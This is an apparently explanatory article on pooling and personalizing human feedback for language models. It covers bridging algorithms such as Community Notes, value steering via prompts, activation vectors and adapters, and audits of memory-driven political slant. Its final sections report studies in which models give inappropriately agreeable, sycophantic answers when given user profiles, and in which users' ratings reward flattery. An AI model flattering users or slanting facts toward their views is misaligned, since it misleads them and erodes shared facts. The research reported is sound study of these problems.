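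Nash learning from human feedback achieves the bound by looking for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. In the care-home example, it would always give A, with or without C. In the three-way cycle, it would give each answer a third of the time. When β is 4.6, it guarantees users at least 43% of the best possible average (1 divided by 2.34).

The guarantees for RLHF are weaker. If the developer doesn't limit how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour and draws the answers in each comparison independently, distortion can't exceed the square of the bound, or about 5.5, which guarantees only 18% of the best average. If the developer limits this movement, distortion can grow exponentially with β. For some ways of choosing which answers to compare, it has no upper limit.

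These are worst cases from populations that Gölz and colleagues constructed, so we can't tell from them how much a typical chatbot's users lose. But they do establish that more ratings of the same kind won't necessarily fix a model trained on badly pooled ratings. The measure is also about satisfaction, so an answer that flatters everybody could score perfectly on it.

### Counting agreement between people who usually disagree

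Nash learning still lets a large group outvote a smaller one. Bridging tries to prevent this by giving more weight to a judgement when people who usually disagree both endorse it. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes everybody sees.

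Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The overall mean μ reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful, and the rater intercept *i*ᵤ reflects how lenient the rater is. The rater factor *f*ᵤ and the note factor *f*ₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction when the two viewpoints match and lowers it when they are opposed. The note intercept *i*ₙ is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency can't account for, and the algorithm uses it as the note's score.

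The algorithm estimates each rater's factor from the ratings alone, without labels for who is on the left or the right, so people who tend to agree get similar factors. It also penalizes large values, five times more heavily for intercepts than for factors. The fit therefore attributes as much of the rating pattern as it can to viewpoint, and a note gets a high intercept only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful.

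Suppose two notes have ten ratings each and μ is 0.2. No rater is unusually lenient or strict, and every rater has a factor of +1 or −1.

| | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Total helpful | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 8 of 8 say helpful | 0 of 2 say helpful | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second note | 4 of 5 say helpful | 4 of 5 say helpful | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

For the first note, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 from one side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 from the other, matching the actual ratings. For the second, it predicts 0.8 from both. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear publicly, and one at −0.08 or below was marked unhelpful. So the second note appears and the first doesn't, although an ordinary vote would have treated them identically. The penalty would lower both intercepts somewhat but wouldn't change either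 result. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a note also effectively needed ten ratings to appear and five to be marked unhelpful. A developer could score a chatbot's answers in the same way and train on the intercept instead of the average rating.

Bridging chose better notes than ordinary voting in a December 2021 survey of 7,387 users by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter. People who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful, the reduction was 22%. Democrats found the bridged notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by the baseline methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

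The 41% is probably too high, because the company used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the one that scores best usually does so partly by luck. A second survey, of 15,935 people in April 2022, found a reduction of 26%, although it also included notes slightly below the threshold for public display. Notes also affect what people share. Miller and colleagues cite one later study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

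AI models now write many of the notes. X has let them propose notes since September 2025, while human raters still decide which ones appear. In June 2026, one AI system built by the Community Notes team wrote 41% of the proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared. Its notes received only 22% of the raters' votes. The team trained one of the system's models on past notes and ratings to write notes that people would find helpful. Other models discard drafts that seem likely to fail, and the system deletes a published proposal when early ratings look bad.

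This is much like RLHF with a bridging score as the reward. Raters decide whether each note is accepted, but a model has already predicted that they will accept many of the notes they see. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) adds that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. Human writers still matter, because 30% of the posts with a public note had no AI proposal.

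Bridging often produces no verdict. Miller and colleagues report that among human-written notes with enough ratings to judge, about 10% appeared publicly and 9% were marked unhelpful, which leaves roughly 80% undecided. Coverage can also be low. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram, whose owner Meta has adopted a similar system, covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. A social network can leave a post without a note, but the model has to respond when Nora asks about her father.

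### A bridging rule for chatbots

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a rule he calls maximum equal approval. When somebody asks about a controversial topic, the model should give an answer that the same percentage of people on every side would say fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Raters judge whether the answer represents their view fairly among others, not whether it is the answer they wanted. Stray compares this to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, under which the parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their positions accurately.

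Suppose 80% of one side and 20% of the other approve of one answer, 45% of each side approve of another, and 10% of each side approve of a third. The rule selects the 45% answer. The result is less clear if 60% of one side and 50% of the other approve of a fourth answer. If the rule requires equal percentages, it excludes this answer, even though both sides like it better than the 45% answer. But Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. On that reading the fourth answer wins, because at least 50% of each side approve of it. The second reading seems better, since there is little point in lowering approval on both sides just to make it equal.

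To apply the rule, a developer would survey people on each side about many versions of an answer, or train a model to predict what they would say. Nobody has yet shown how well this works. Stray illustrated the idea with three answers from a small Llama model to the question of whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One leaned towards no, one leaned towards yes, and one set out arguments for both. He thought the last was probably the best default but didn't survey anyone. He also warns that on a question this bitter, the best answer might win only 20% approval from each side, because partisans tend to see even balanced reporting as biased.

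Martin and Nora might both approve of an answer that explained the duty many people feel towards their parents, what a person loses by giving up a career, and the risks of another fall, and they might agree that it treated their views fairly. But both asked what to do, and a fair account of the debate doesn't answer that question. If the answer also recommended a care home, Martin may still call it wrong. Maximum equal approval is better suited to questions about a controversy than to requests for advice, though it could still stop a model that gives advice from presenting one side's values as the only ones.

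### Where agreement misleads

The obvious objection to bridging is that both sides can share a mistake, and one side can reject a correct answer because it is unwelcome. Defenders can point to a study, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is good evidence about the notes that appeared, on a subject with plenty of solid research, but it doesn't measure how many accurate notes stayed hidden because one side disliked them.

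Stray replies that if people on each side care about accuracy, they will refuse to approve an answer that leaves out important evidence or contains bad arguments. He also accepts that a model shouldn't hedge about the shape of the earth every time it comes up. For disputes of fact, then, a developer should rely on evidence first and use bridging only to choose the wording, if at all. This requires separating the factual part of a correction from the rest, which Martin and Nora did not do.

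Raters can also coordinate. The Columbia Journalism Review has reported that some operators of large channels urged their followers to rate particular notes as unhelpful. Bridging offers some protection because when people always vote together, the formula attributes their votes to a shared viewpoint. The original algorithm also ignored raters whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. This filter and a related one for people who wrote poor notes removed about half of all raters, presumably including some honest people with unusual opinions. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) criticizes the model for giving all raters equal influence after accounting for ideology. Weighting careful raters more heavily might make manipulation harder, but the developer would then have to decide who counts as careful.

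A small group that alone bears a harm can be outvoted under bridging too. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Ordinary pooling trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most customers gain a little, while some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

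Bridging between left and right wouldn't save the grants. Well-off students on both sides would prefer other content, and poorer students would be a minority on each side, so the algorithm would treat the majority's preference as a broad consensus. Wojcik and colleagues used only one viewpoint factor, partly because adding a second barely reduced the prediction error (from 0.076 to 0.073). That was sensible for predicting ratings on average, but a factor that matters only to a small group will rarely reduce the average error by much.

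Stray's rule could do better, because the sides depend on the topic and a small side counts as much as a large one. If low-income students are a side, an answer that omits the grants will get little approval from them. An older method, jury learning, gives a developer similar control. Gordon and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where people disagree about the right label. Their system predicts how each rater would judge a comment. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as how many members belong to the group that a comment targets, and the system reports the verdict of such juries. A developer could also reserve seats for low-income students.

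Both methods protect only the groups someone thought to include, and they can also protect a group whose objections are unreasonable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Neither equal approval nor a reserved seat distinguishes a student who needs a grant from a faction that wants its own view in every answer.

All of these rules become less restrictive if different groups can get different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, start with the simplest case, in which two equally large groups have different favourites among two answers, and each group values its favourite at 1 and the other answer at 0. Giving everyone the same answer, or the same mixture of the two, produces an average value of 0.5 per user. Giving each group its favourite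 raises the average to 1.

Real groups overlap, since one person can be young, religious and a nurse. Training a separate model for every combination would leave very little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues found a method that learns from one comparison per user and, with enough data, brings every group on a chosen list within the bound of Gölz and colleagues at the same time. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Even the single shared mixture did far better here than the worst case allows, but the test doesn't show how either method would handle moral disagreements.

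When the members of a group share a favourite answer, their distortion can approach 1. When the developer's information about users doesn't predict what they prefer, the method can't improve on the old worst case. This seriously limits the method in disputes of value, because people of the same sex, ethnicity or politics still disagreed a great deal in the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected. Martin and Nora both work full time and have a father who has started to fall, so a developer that sorted users by their circumstances could easily put them in the same group.

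## How is a model steered to one user's values, and how well does it work?

To satisfy both Martin and Nora, a developer has to learn something about each of them and use it to change the answer. Some personalization changes only style, such as length or tone, while value steering changes which values an answer gives weight to. Martin's answer might begin with what he owes his father, and Nora's with her right to a working life.

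### Four ways to change an answer

The simplest technique is for the developer to add text to the prompt before the user's question. This text can be an instruction, a description of the user's values or extracts from earlier conversations. Adding it doesn't change the model's weights. Saved instructions and memory normally work this way. Because a user's history can be very long, many systems retrieve only the few past items that most resemble the new question.

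*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 pairs of answers, in which one answer met a particular user's needs and the other was written to ignore them. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the models worse at picking the right answer. Their accuracy recovered, and often improved, when a separate model first turned those questions into a short list of what the user would want. The best result on any topic, 76%, came from a model that had no information about the user, so many of these supposedly personal preferences were easy to guess without it.

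A second technique changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model. The model updates these numbers in a series of steps called layers. To steer towards a value, the developer collects pairs of answers in which one expresses the value and the other doesn't, runs the model on both, and works out the typical difference between their activations. This gives a direction *v*, which the developer adds while the model writes a new answer:

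$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the original activation and α is the strength of the steering. If α is too small, steering has little effect, and if it is too large, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. The direction is usually the same for every question, but *FleetPilot* (2026) describes a variant that builds a new one for each question from the user's history and also keeps the retrieved text in the prompt.

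Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering vectors for 36 writing preferences. The vectors worked well for formal tone and step-by-step structure, but not for rhyme or screenplay format. Many of them had less effect on emails and summaries than on short questions, and with every method the researchers used to combine vectors, each one weakened as they added more. These preferences were about style rather than values, but steering a model to a user's values also has to work on new kinds of request and handle several values at once.

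The third technique trains a small add-on, or adapter, while the model's own numbers stay fixed. In the common form called LoRA, the developer takes a large grid of the model's numbers, *W*, and adds the product of two thin grids, *B* and *A*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a *B* with 16 columns and an *A* with 16 rows together contain about 131,000. The developer trains *B* and *A* on pairs of answers until the preferred answer in each pair becomes more likely. The developer can train a separate adapter for each user or value and load whichever is needed.

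The fourth technique personalizes the reward model, so that the same answer can score differently for different users. Training a separate reward model for everybody would take far more ratings than most people will ever give. PAL, a method from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, instead treats each user as a mixture of a few typical users, or prototypes. In one version, user *u*'s score for an answer is

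$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{uk}\, r_k(x,y)$$

where *r*ₖ is the score from prototype *k*, and the weights *w* are never negative and add up to 1. The developer learns the prototypes from everybody's comparisons. A new user then only has to make enough comparisons to fix the weights.

Suppose there are two prototypes and two possible answers to the care-home question. All the numbers are invented.

| | Look after him at home | Move him to a care home |
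|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second prototype | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Martin (90% first, 10% second) | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Nora (20% first, 80% second) | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The developer can use these scores to change what each user sees, either by having the model write several answers and showing the one with the highest score for that user, or by training the model on the scores.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts. With ten comparisons from each new user, it predicted 92% of their choices, compared with 55% for an earlier method that treats all new users alike. But the preferences were artificial and about as easy to tell apart as possible, with one group always wanting the longer summary and the other the shorter. On real people's choices between images, PAL did well even with a single prototype, which means without any personalization. Ma and colleagues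 later found that PAL performed at chance level (49% to 51%), but their data had only one question per user, so PAL had almost no data for learning each user's weights.

### From a questionnaire to an answer

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) applied the first three techniques to values. They used a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and dominance. Schwartz's theory treats none of these values as good or bad in itself, and people differ in how they rank them.

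Each user first completes a questionnaire with 57 short descriptions of people, rating from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them. The system averages the ratings for each value and adjusts for the user's overall average. A positive score *u* therefore means that the value matters more to this user than most values do. When the user asks a question, a language model acting as a classifier gives each value a relevance score *r* of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two:

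$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

The two values with the highest products steer the answer. The system also picks up to two values that are relevant to the question but have negative scores, so that the model can rank them lower. If the question raises no values, the system doesn't change the answer.

Here is how that might work for Nora, with invented scores for six of the values.

| Value | Importance to Nora | Relevance to her question | Product |
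|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to act as one chooses | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Achievement | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Caring for people close to her | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Personal security | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Protecting nature | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | −1.4 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

The selected values are freedom and achievement. The prompt will describe Nora as someone who strongly values both, with tradition as a lower priority, and will instruct the model not to name these values in its answer. It will leave out caring, although caring matters to her more than most values do and the question is about her father. If the classifier had given achievement a relevance of 0 instead of 0.5, caring would have taken its place. The choice of values therefore depends heavily on how the classifier judges the question. Nora never sees that judgement, and it is the same for every user.

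Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. They used most of these to build the steering directions and adapters, and kept 132 for the final test. From a survey of 959 Americans, they selected 152 value profiles, eight for each value, that were as different as possible, so the results don't describe an average of the population. Each method produced 20,064 answers, one for every test scenario and profile.

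They also looked for such conflicts in 10,000 real opening messages to a chatbot. Of these, 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those 92 contained a clear conflict of values. This share is small, but it leaves out conflicts that emerge later in a conversation or in other kinds of task.

A language model then rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value, and the researchers compared the order of those ratings with the order in the user's profile. They measured the match with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A second model rated each answer's logic from 1 to 5.

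| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Logic (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 0.34 | – | 3.46 |
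| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.54 | – | 3.16 |
| Adapters | 0.38 | 0.25 | – | 3.70 |
| Adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | – | 3.41 |

Demographic details achieved practically nothing. That fits the earlier finding that people of the same sex or politics often rate answers differently.

Selecting values worked better than listing all 19, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh emphasize. However, the advantage seems to depend on including the user's lower priorities. In a separate run on Llama, removing them reduced the selected-values prompt's score from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as the full list's score. The prompt apparently needs to include what Nora would give up for her freedom as well as the fact that she values it.

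In one scenario, a person who has been offered a six-month residency to produce a series about street vendors also organizes medicine deliveries for three older neighbours and helps a sister with newborn twins. The value profile rated achievement, independence and resources highest, and caring about average. The model recommended staying when it didn't have the profile, but recommended going with every method of applying it. The answers written with activation steering didn't mention the neighbours or the sister, whether or not the prompt also contained the selected values.

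### Does a better match mean better advice?

Even the strongest method falls well short of a perfect match. On Llama, it raised the overlap between the user's most important relevant value and the one the answer expressed most from 0.22 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers required every answer to take a clear side in two to four sentences. A chatbot free to discuss both sides might show a smaller effect.

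It's also hard to tell how much of the improvement a person would notice. In one check, 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. For the two values being promoted, the average rating was 4.44 without personalization and 4.62 with the selected values in the prompt. Ratings for the other values didn't change. The steering therefore worked as intended, but the increase was only 0.18 points. The check didn't include the adapters, which had a larger effect according to the automatic judge.

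People rated the logic of the adapter answers at 3.88, higher than the judge's 3.41 but lower than the 4.10 they gave unpersonalized answers. Different people's ratings of the same answer agreed only weakly, so this is fairly limited evidence that the advice stayed sound.

Neither check measured whether the personalized advice was better. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose to measure agreement with the profile instead of satisfaction, because people can like an answer for reasons unrelated to their values. This avoids rewarding flattery, but it doesn't show whether Nora would find the steered answer more useful.

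All three models are also small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model may follow a value profile more closely from the prompt alone, so there may be less reason to alter its activations or train adapters. With Qwen, adding activation steering to the selected values in the prompt already barely changed the score.

### Learning from ratings instead

Few users will answer 57 questions before asking their own, so a developer may prefer to learn users' preferences from ratings. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. It measured how often a reward model correctly predicted which of two answers a user would choose, so random guessing would score 50%.

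The paper's main result is that the methods differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. This matches a gap of 36 percentage points on P-SOUPS, an artificial dataset whose simulated users want opposite things, such as simple or expert language. The best method, which learns what users have in common along with a code for each user, correctly predicted 86% of choices. A model given only an ID for each user predicted 50%, and a shared model with no information about the user predicted 49%.

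On summaries rated by five real people, the best method reached 68% and the shared model 64%. Each rater agreed with the majority's choice 81% to 87% of the time, so personalization could add little. The 36 points therefore measure what personalization can do when users disagree on almost every choice, which is rare in ordinary use.

Retrieving a user's earlier choices and putting them in the prompt did no better than chance on any of the datasets. The test used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and newer models are much better at using examples, so the result is probably weak evidence of how well memory works in current products.

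Dong and colleagues also report that personalization can reduce performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%. They started with a reward model that picked the safer answer in 92% of pairs in a standard safety test, and trained it further on users' preferences. After training on P-SOUPS, the separate models for individual users averaged 82%, while the shared model and the one that received only user IDs both fell to 70%.

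A safety loss of about 20 points appeared only in the two models that had failed to learn anyone's preferences. A likely explanation is that further training on unrelated ratings makes a reward model lose some of its earlier safety training, and that contradictory ratings make this worse. Personalization limited the loss here but didn't prevent it. These results come from reward models' choices, so they don't show how much more dangerous a chatbot's answers would become.

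A method trained to predict people's preferences from a few examples reached 83% accuracy on new simulated users after 30 comparisons, close to the 85% reached by models trained on those users' full data. But the simulated users never contradicted themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found contradictions when they compared real people's repeated ratings, so Nora would probably need to make more than 30 comparisons for the method to predict her preferences as accurately.

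### Does a correction teach the value behind it?

A model can predict a user's choices without having learned the reasons for them. Suppose Martin has always preferred warm, slow answers that stress family duty to brisk ones that stress independence. He might care about duty, warmth, or both. Now he has to choose between a warm answer that recommends a care home and a brisk one that recommends looking after his father. If he cares more about duty, a model that has learned only his taste in tone will wrongly predict that he'll choose the warm answer.

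*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this problem. The researchers showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user had made between two AI tools. Every tool the user chose combined the same value with the same surface feature. For instance, the user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and adapts to its user over one that corrects past mistakes and stays the same. The researchers then swapped the surface features and asked the model whether the user would choose by the value or by the surface feature.

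Across nine models and more than 100,000 predictions, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25%, apparently because they kept returning to the surface features in their reasoning. Explicitly telling them to look for the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

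We can't treat the other 70% as mistakes, because the value and the surface feature predicted the user's choices equally well in the examples. Some people may care more about whether a tool adapts to them than about its moral priorities. The researchers' studies with human participants didn't include this guessing task, so we don't know whether a person would have done better. Real preferences also seldom fit two explanations equally well. But the test does show which explanation these models tend to choose when a correction is ambiguous, and a thumbs-down is very ambiguous. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and later ones may show a weaker tendency.

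The models did much better when the researchers told them which value each option represented, so the difficulty was in working out the value rather than applying it. That favours asking users about their values, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh's questionnaire does, over guessing them from ratings. It also makes Martin's typed complaint that children owe their parents care far more useful to a model than his thumbs-down.

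### Which users does steering serve worst?

A developer who knows a user's values can sometimes change which side a model takes in a single answer, but keeping it on that side is harder. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations between three models and a simulated user. The developer's steering and the user each pushed the model towards one of two opposed values, such as self-direction and security, or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power. A second program estimated from the model's activations which value was stronger.

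When the developer and the user pushed the model towards opposing values, the value it had favoured from the start prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference which of them was pushing for that value. The effect could wear off even when both pushed for the same value. When the prompt and the user both favoured power, the smaller Llama model had drifted back to universalism by the seventh turn. Activation steering led to less drift but sometimes made the text incoherent. When the researchers steered Qwen towards security, its answers fell into loops, and their coherence dropped from about 84 out of 100 to 25.

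The program's estimates were only moderately accurate, and nobody checked them against human readers. Still, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a similar pattern with a different measure. Self-enhancement values, which concern achievement, power, status and wealth, were the hardest to steer towards. With adapters and selected values in the prompt, Qwen scored 0.68 for users who put concern for all people first, 0.52 for those who put dominance first and 0.47 for those who put achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' cautious, helpful defaults make this steering harder.

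Steering does help these users. The score for dominance rose by 0.56 from −0.04, slightly more than the 0.51 rise for concern for all people. It ended lower mainly because it started lower. Steering might work well for Martin, since the score for users who put tradition first rose from 0.18 to 0.64. The outcome for Nora is less clear, because users who put freedom of action first reached only 0.51 in the same test, but all three of Liscio's models favoured self-direction over security without any steering.

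People with unusual preferences can also lose out, whatever their values are. One of Dong's simulated users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared reward model predicted 35% of this user's choices, worse than a coin toss, while a separate model trained only on this user's ratings predicted 71%. The method with the best average accuracy across all users, which a developer comparing averages would have picked, predicted only 57% because it also relies on other users' preferences.

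PAL has a similar weakness, which more ratings from the user won't fix. Suppose a third answer to the care-home question is to hire a live-in carer, and the two prototypes from the earlier example score it at 0.2 and 0.3. Every mixture of the prototypes gives one of the other two answers a higher score, so PAL will never rank the live-in carer first, even for a user who would like that answer best. Adding another prototype would help, but the developer would first have to notice that the existing ones don't fit her.

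## What happens when each user is told what that user prefers to hear?

If a user's earlier conversations reveal which party she supports, a chatbot with memory might describe an election in the way she would like. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, checked whether ChatGPT did this in the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

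### A small slant in election answers

The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, where the Senate races were competitive. A browser extension sent the same questions through each participant's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about the candidates' positions or the effects of tariffs. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most. Participants told the researchers about their politics, but this was never passed on to ChatGPT. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory had been on.

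ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, so the researchers compared the two answers without memory to measure this ordinary variation. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than that, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The judges found an outright recommendation on how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since their tone and sources hardly differed.

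The effect is small, about the same as if one answer in twelve moved by one point while the rest stayed the same, although the average doesn't show whether many answers shifted slightly or a few shifted a lot. The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The analysis may have missed some personalization, because the model can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. On the other hand, some of the slant may be relevance. If a farmer asks about tariffs, an answer that begins with crop prices may be the most useful to her, even if a judge thinks it favours one party.

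### How far does a small slant move opinion?

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

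The slant in the Princeton audit therefore probably didn't change many votes, since ChatGPT only shifted its emphasis slightly, whereas the experimental chatbot was trying to persuade. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model leans towards the user's view, because its chatbot always argued the other way. Someone who keeps hearing her own side may not change her mind, but she may become more certain and less prepared for an opponent's argument. And since the slant favours Democrats' views for Democrats and Republicans' views for Republicans, its effects on the vote might largely cancel out while the two groups moved further apart in their views.

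### Different sources for the same question

People who disagree about policy can still argue productively if they accept many of the same facts. Personalization could leave them with fewer shared facts by changing which sources each person sees. The Princeton audit found no substantial change in sources, but *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) found that an explicit memory can cause one.

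Hagar asked six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the midterms, including whether fraud was likely to play a role in deciding them. Each question came with a fixed set of ten articles. Nine came from a balanced mix of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Only the memory about the user varied, and it was usually a single sentence placed just before the question. Across 3,000 answers, a memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the sources rightward, by the equivalent of replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one answer out of five. The models' sources leaned left without any memory, and a memory that the user was a Democrat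 made no clear difference, nor did one that the user kept a houseplant.

Another memory, that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity, made the models 6.3 percentage points more likely on average to cite the misleading article. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited them. A model can cite an article in order to criticize it, so these figures measure exposure to false claims, not endorsement of them. Hagar also gave the models one clear fact about the user in the most prominent position, while ChatGPT has to select from a long history. That may be why the Princeton researchers found so little change in sources.

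Users may also choose the slant of the answers they get. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. The study found that 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. A partisan fact-checker can still reach correct verdicts, but people who trust different fact-checkers may not accept the same verdict.

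Private answers are also harder for other people to correct. A misleading post on X can receive a Community Note because many people see it. If a chatbot gives one user a misleading answer, nobody else sees it, and that user may be the person least likely to object.

### When is agreement a mistake?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta tried to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They labeled each user claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or based on religion or values. An AI grader then classified the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Failing to challenge a claim that needed correction counted against the model, but agreeing with a valid claim didn't. The grader's verdict matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

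They first used the grader to check whether people's ratings reward flattery. For each dataset in the table, they took the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other and subtracted the percentage in which it was less agreeable. A positive number means raters favoured the more agreeable answer.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
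|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF (paid raters imagining they were the user) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (paid raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified because the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. They are the most like ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button of the three groups, because they rated answers to their own questions. The researchers didn't train a model on any of these datasets, so they can't say how much flattery training on such ratings would produce.

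Personalization had a clearer effect. The researchers created 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into wrongly agreeing with a particular invented user, and sent them to 14 models. When a one-paragraph profile of that user came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose in every model, by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus but by 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. The increase fell to 2.42 points when a long conversation about mathematics, science and programming separated the profile from the message.

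The messages were designed to provoke agreement, so the 6.97 points measure how sensitive models are to a profile, not how often real users receive undue agreement. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then compared models' personal advice with and without a memory profile based on those conversations. With the profile, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini, but didn't change significantly for GPT-5.1. The GPT-5.1 result and the tiny increase in Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that a developer can use a profile without making the model much more sycophantic.

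### Why users' ratings don't catch it

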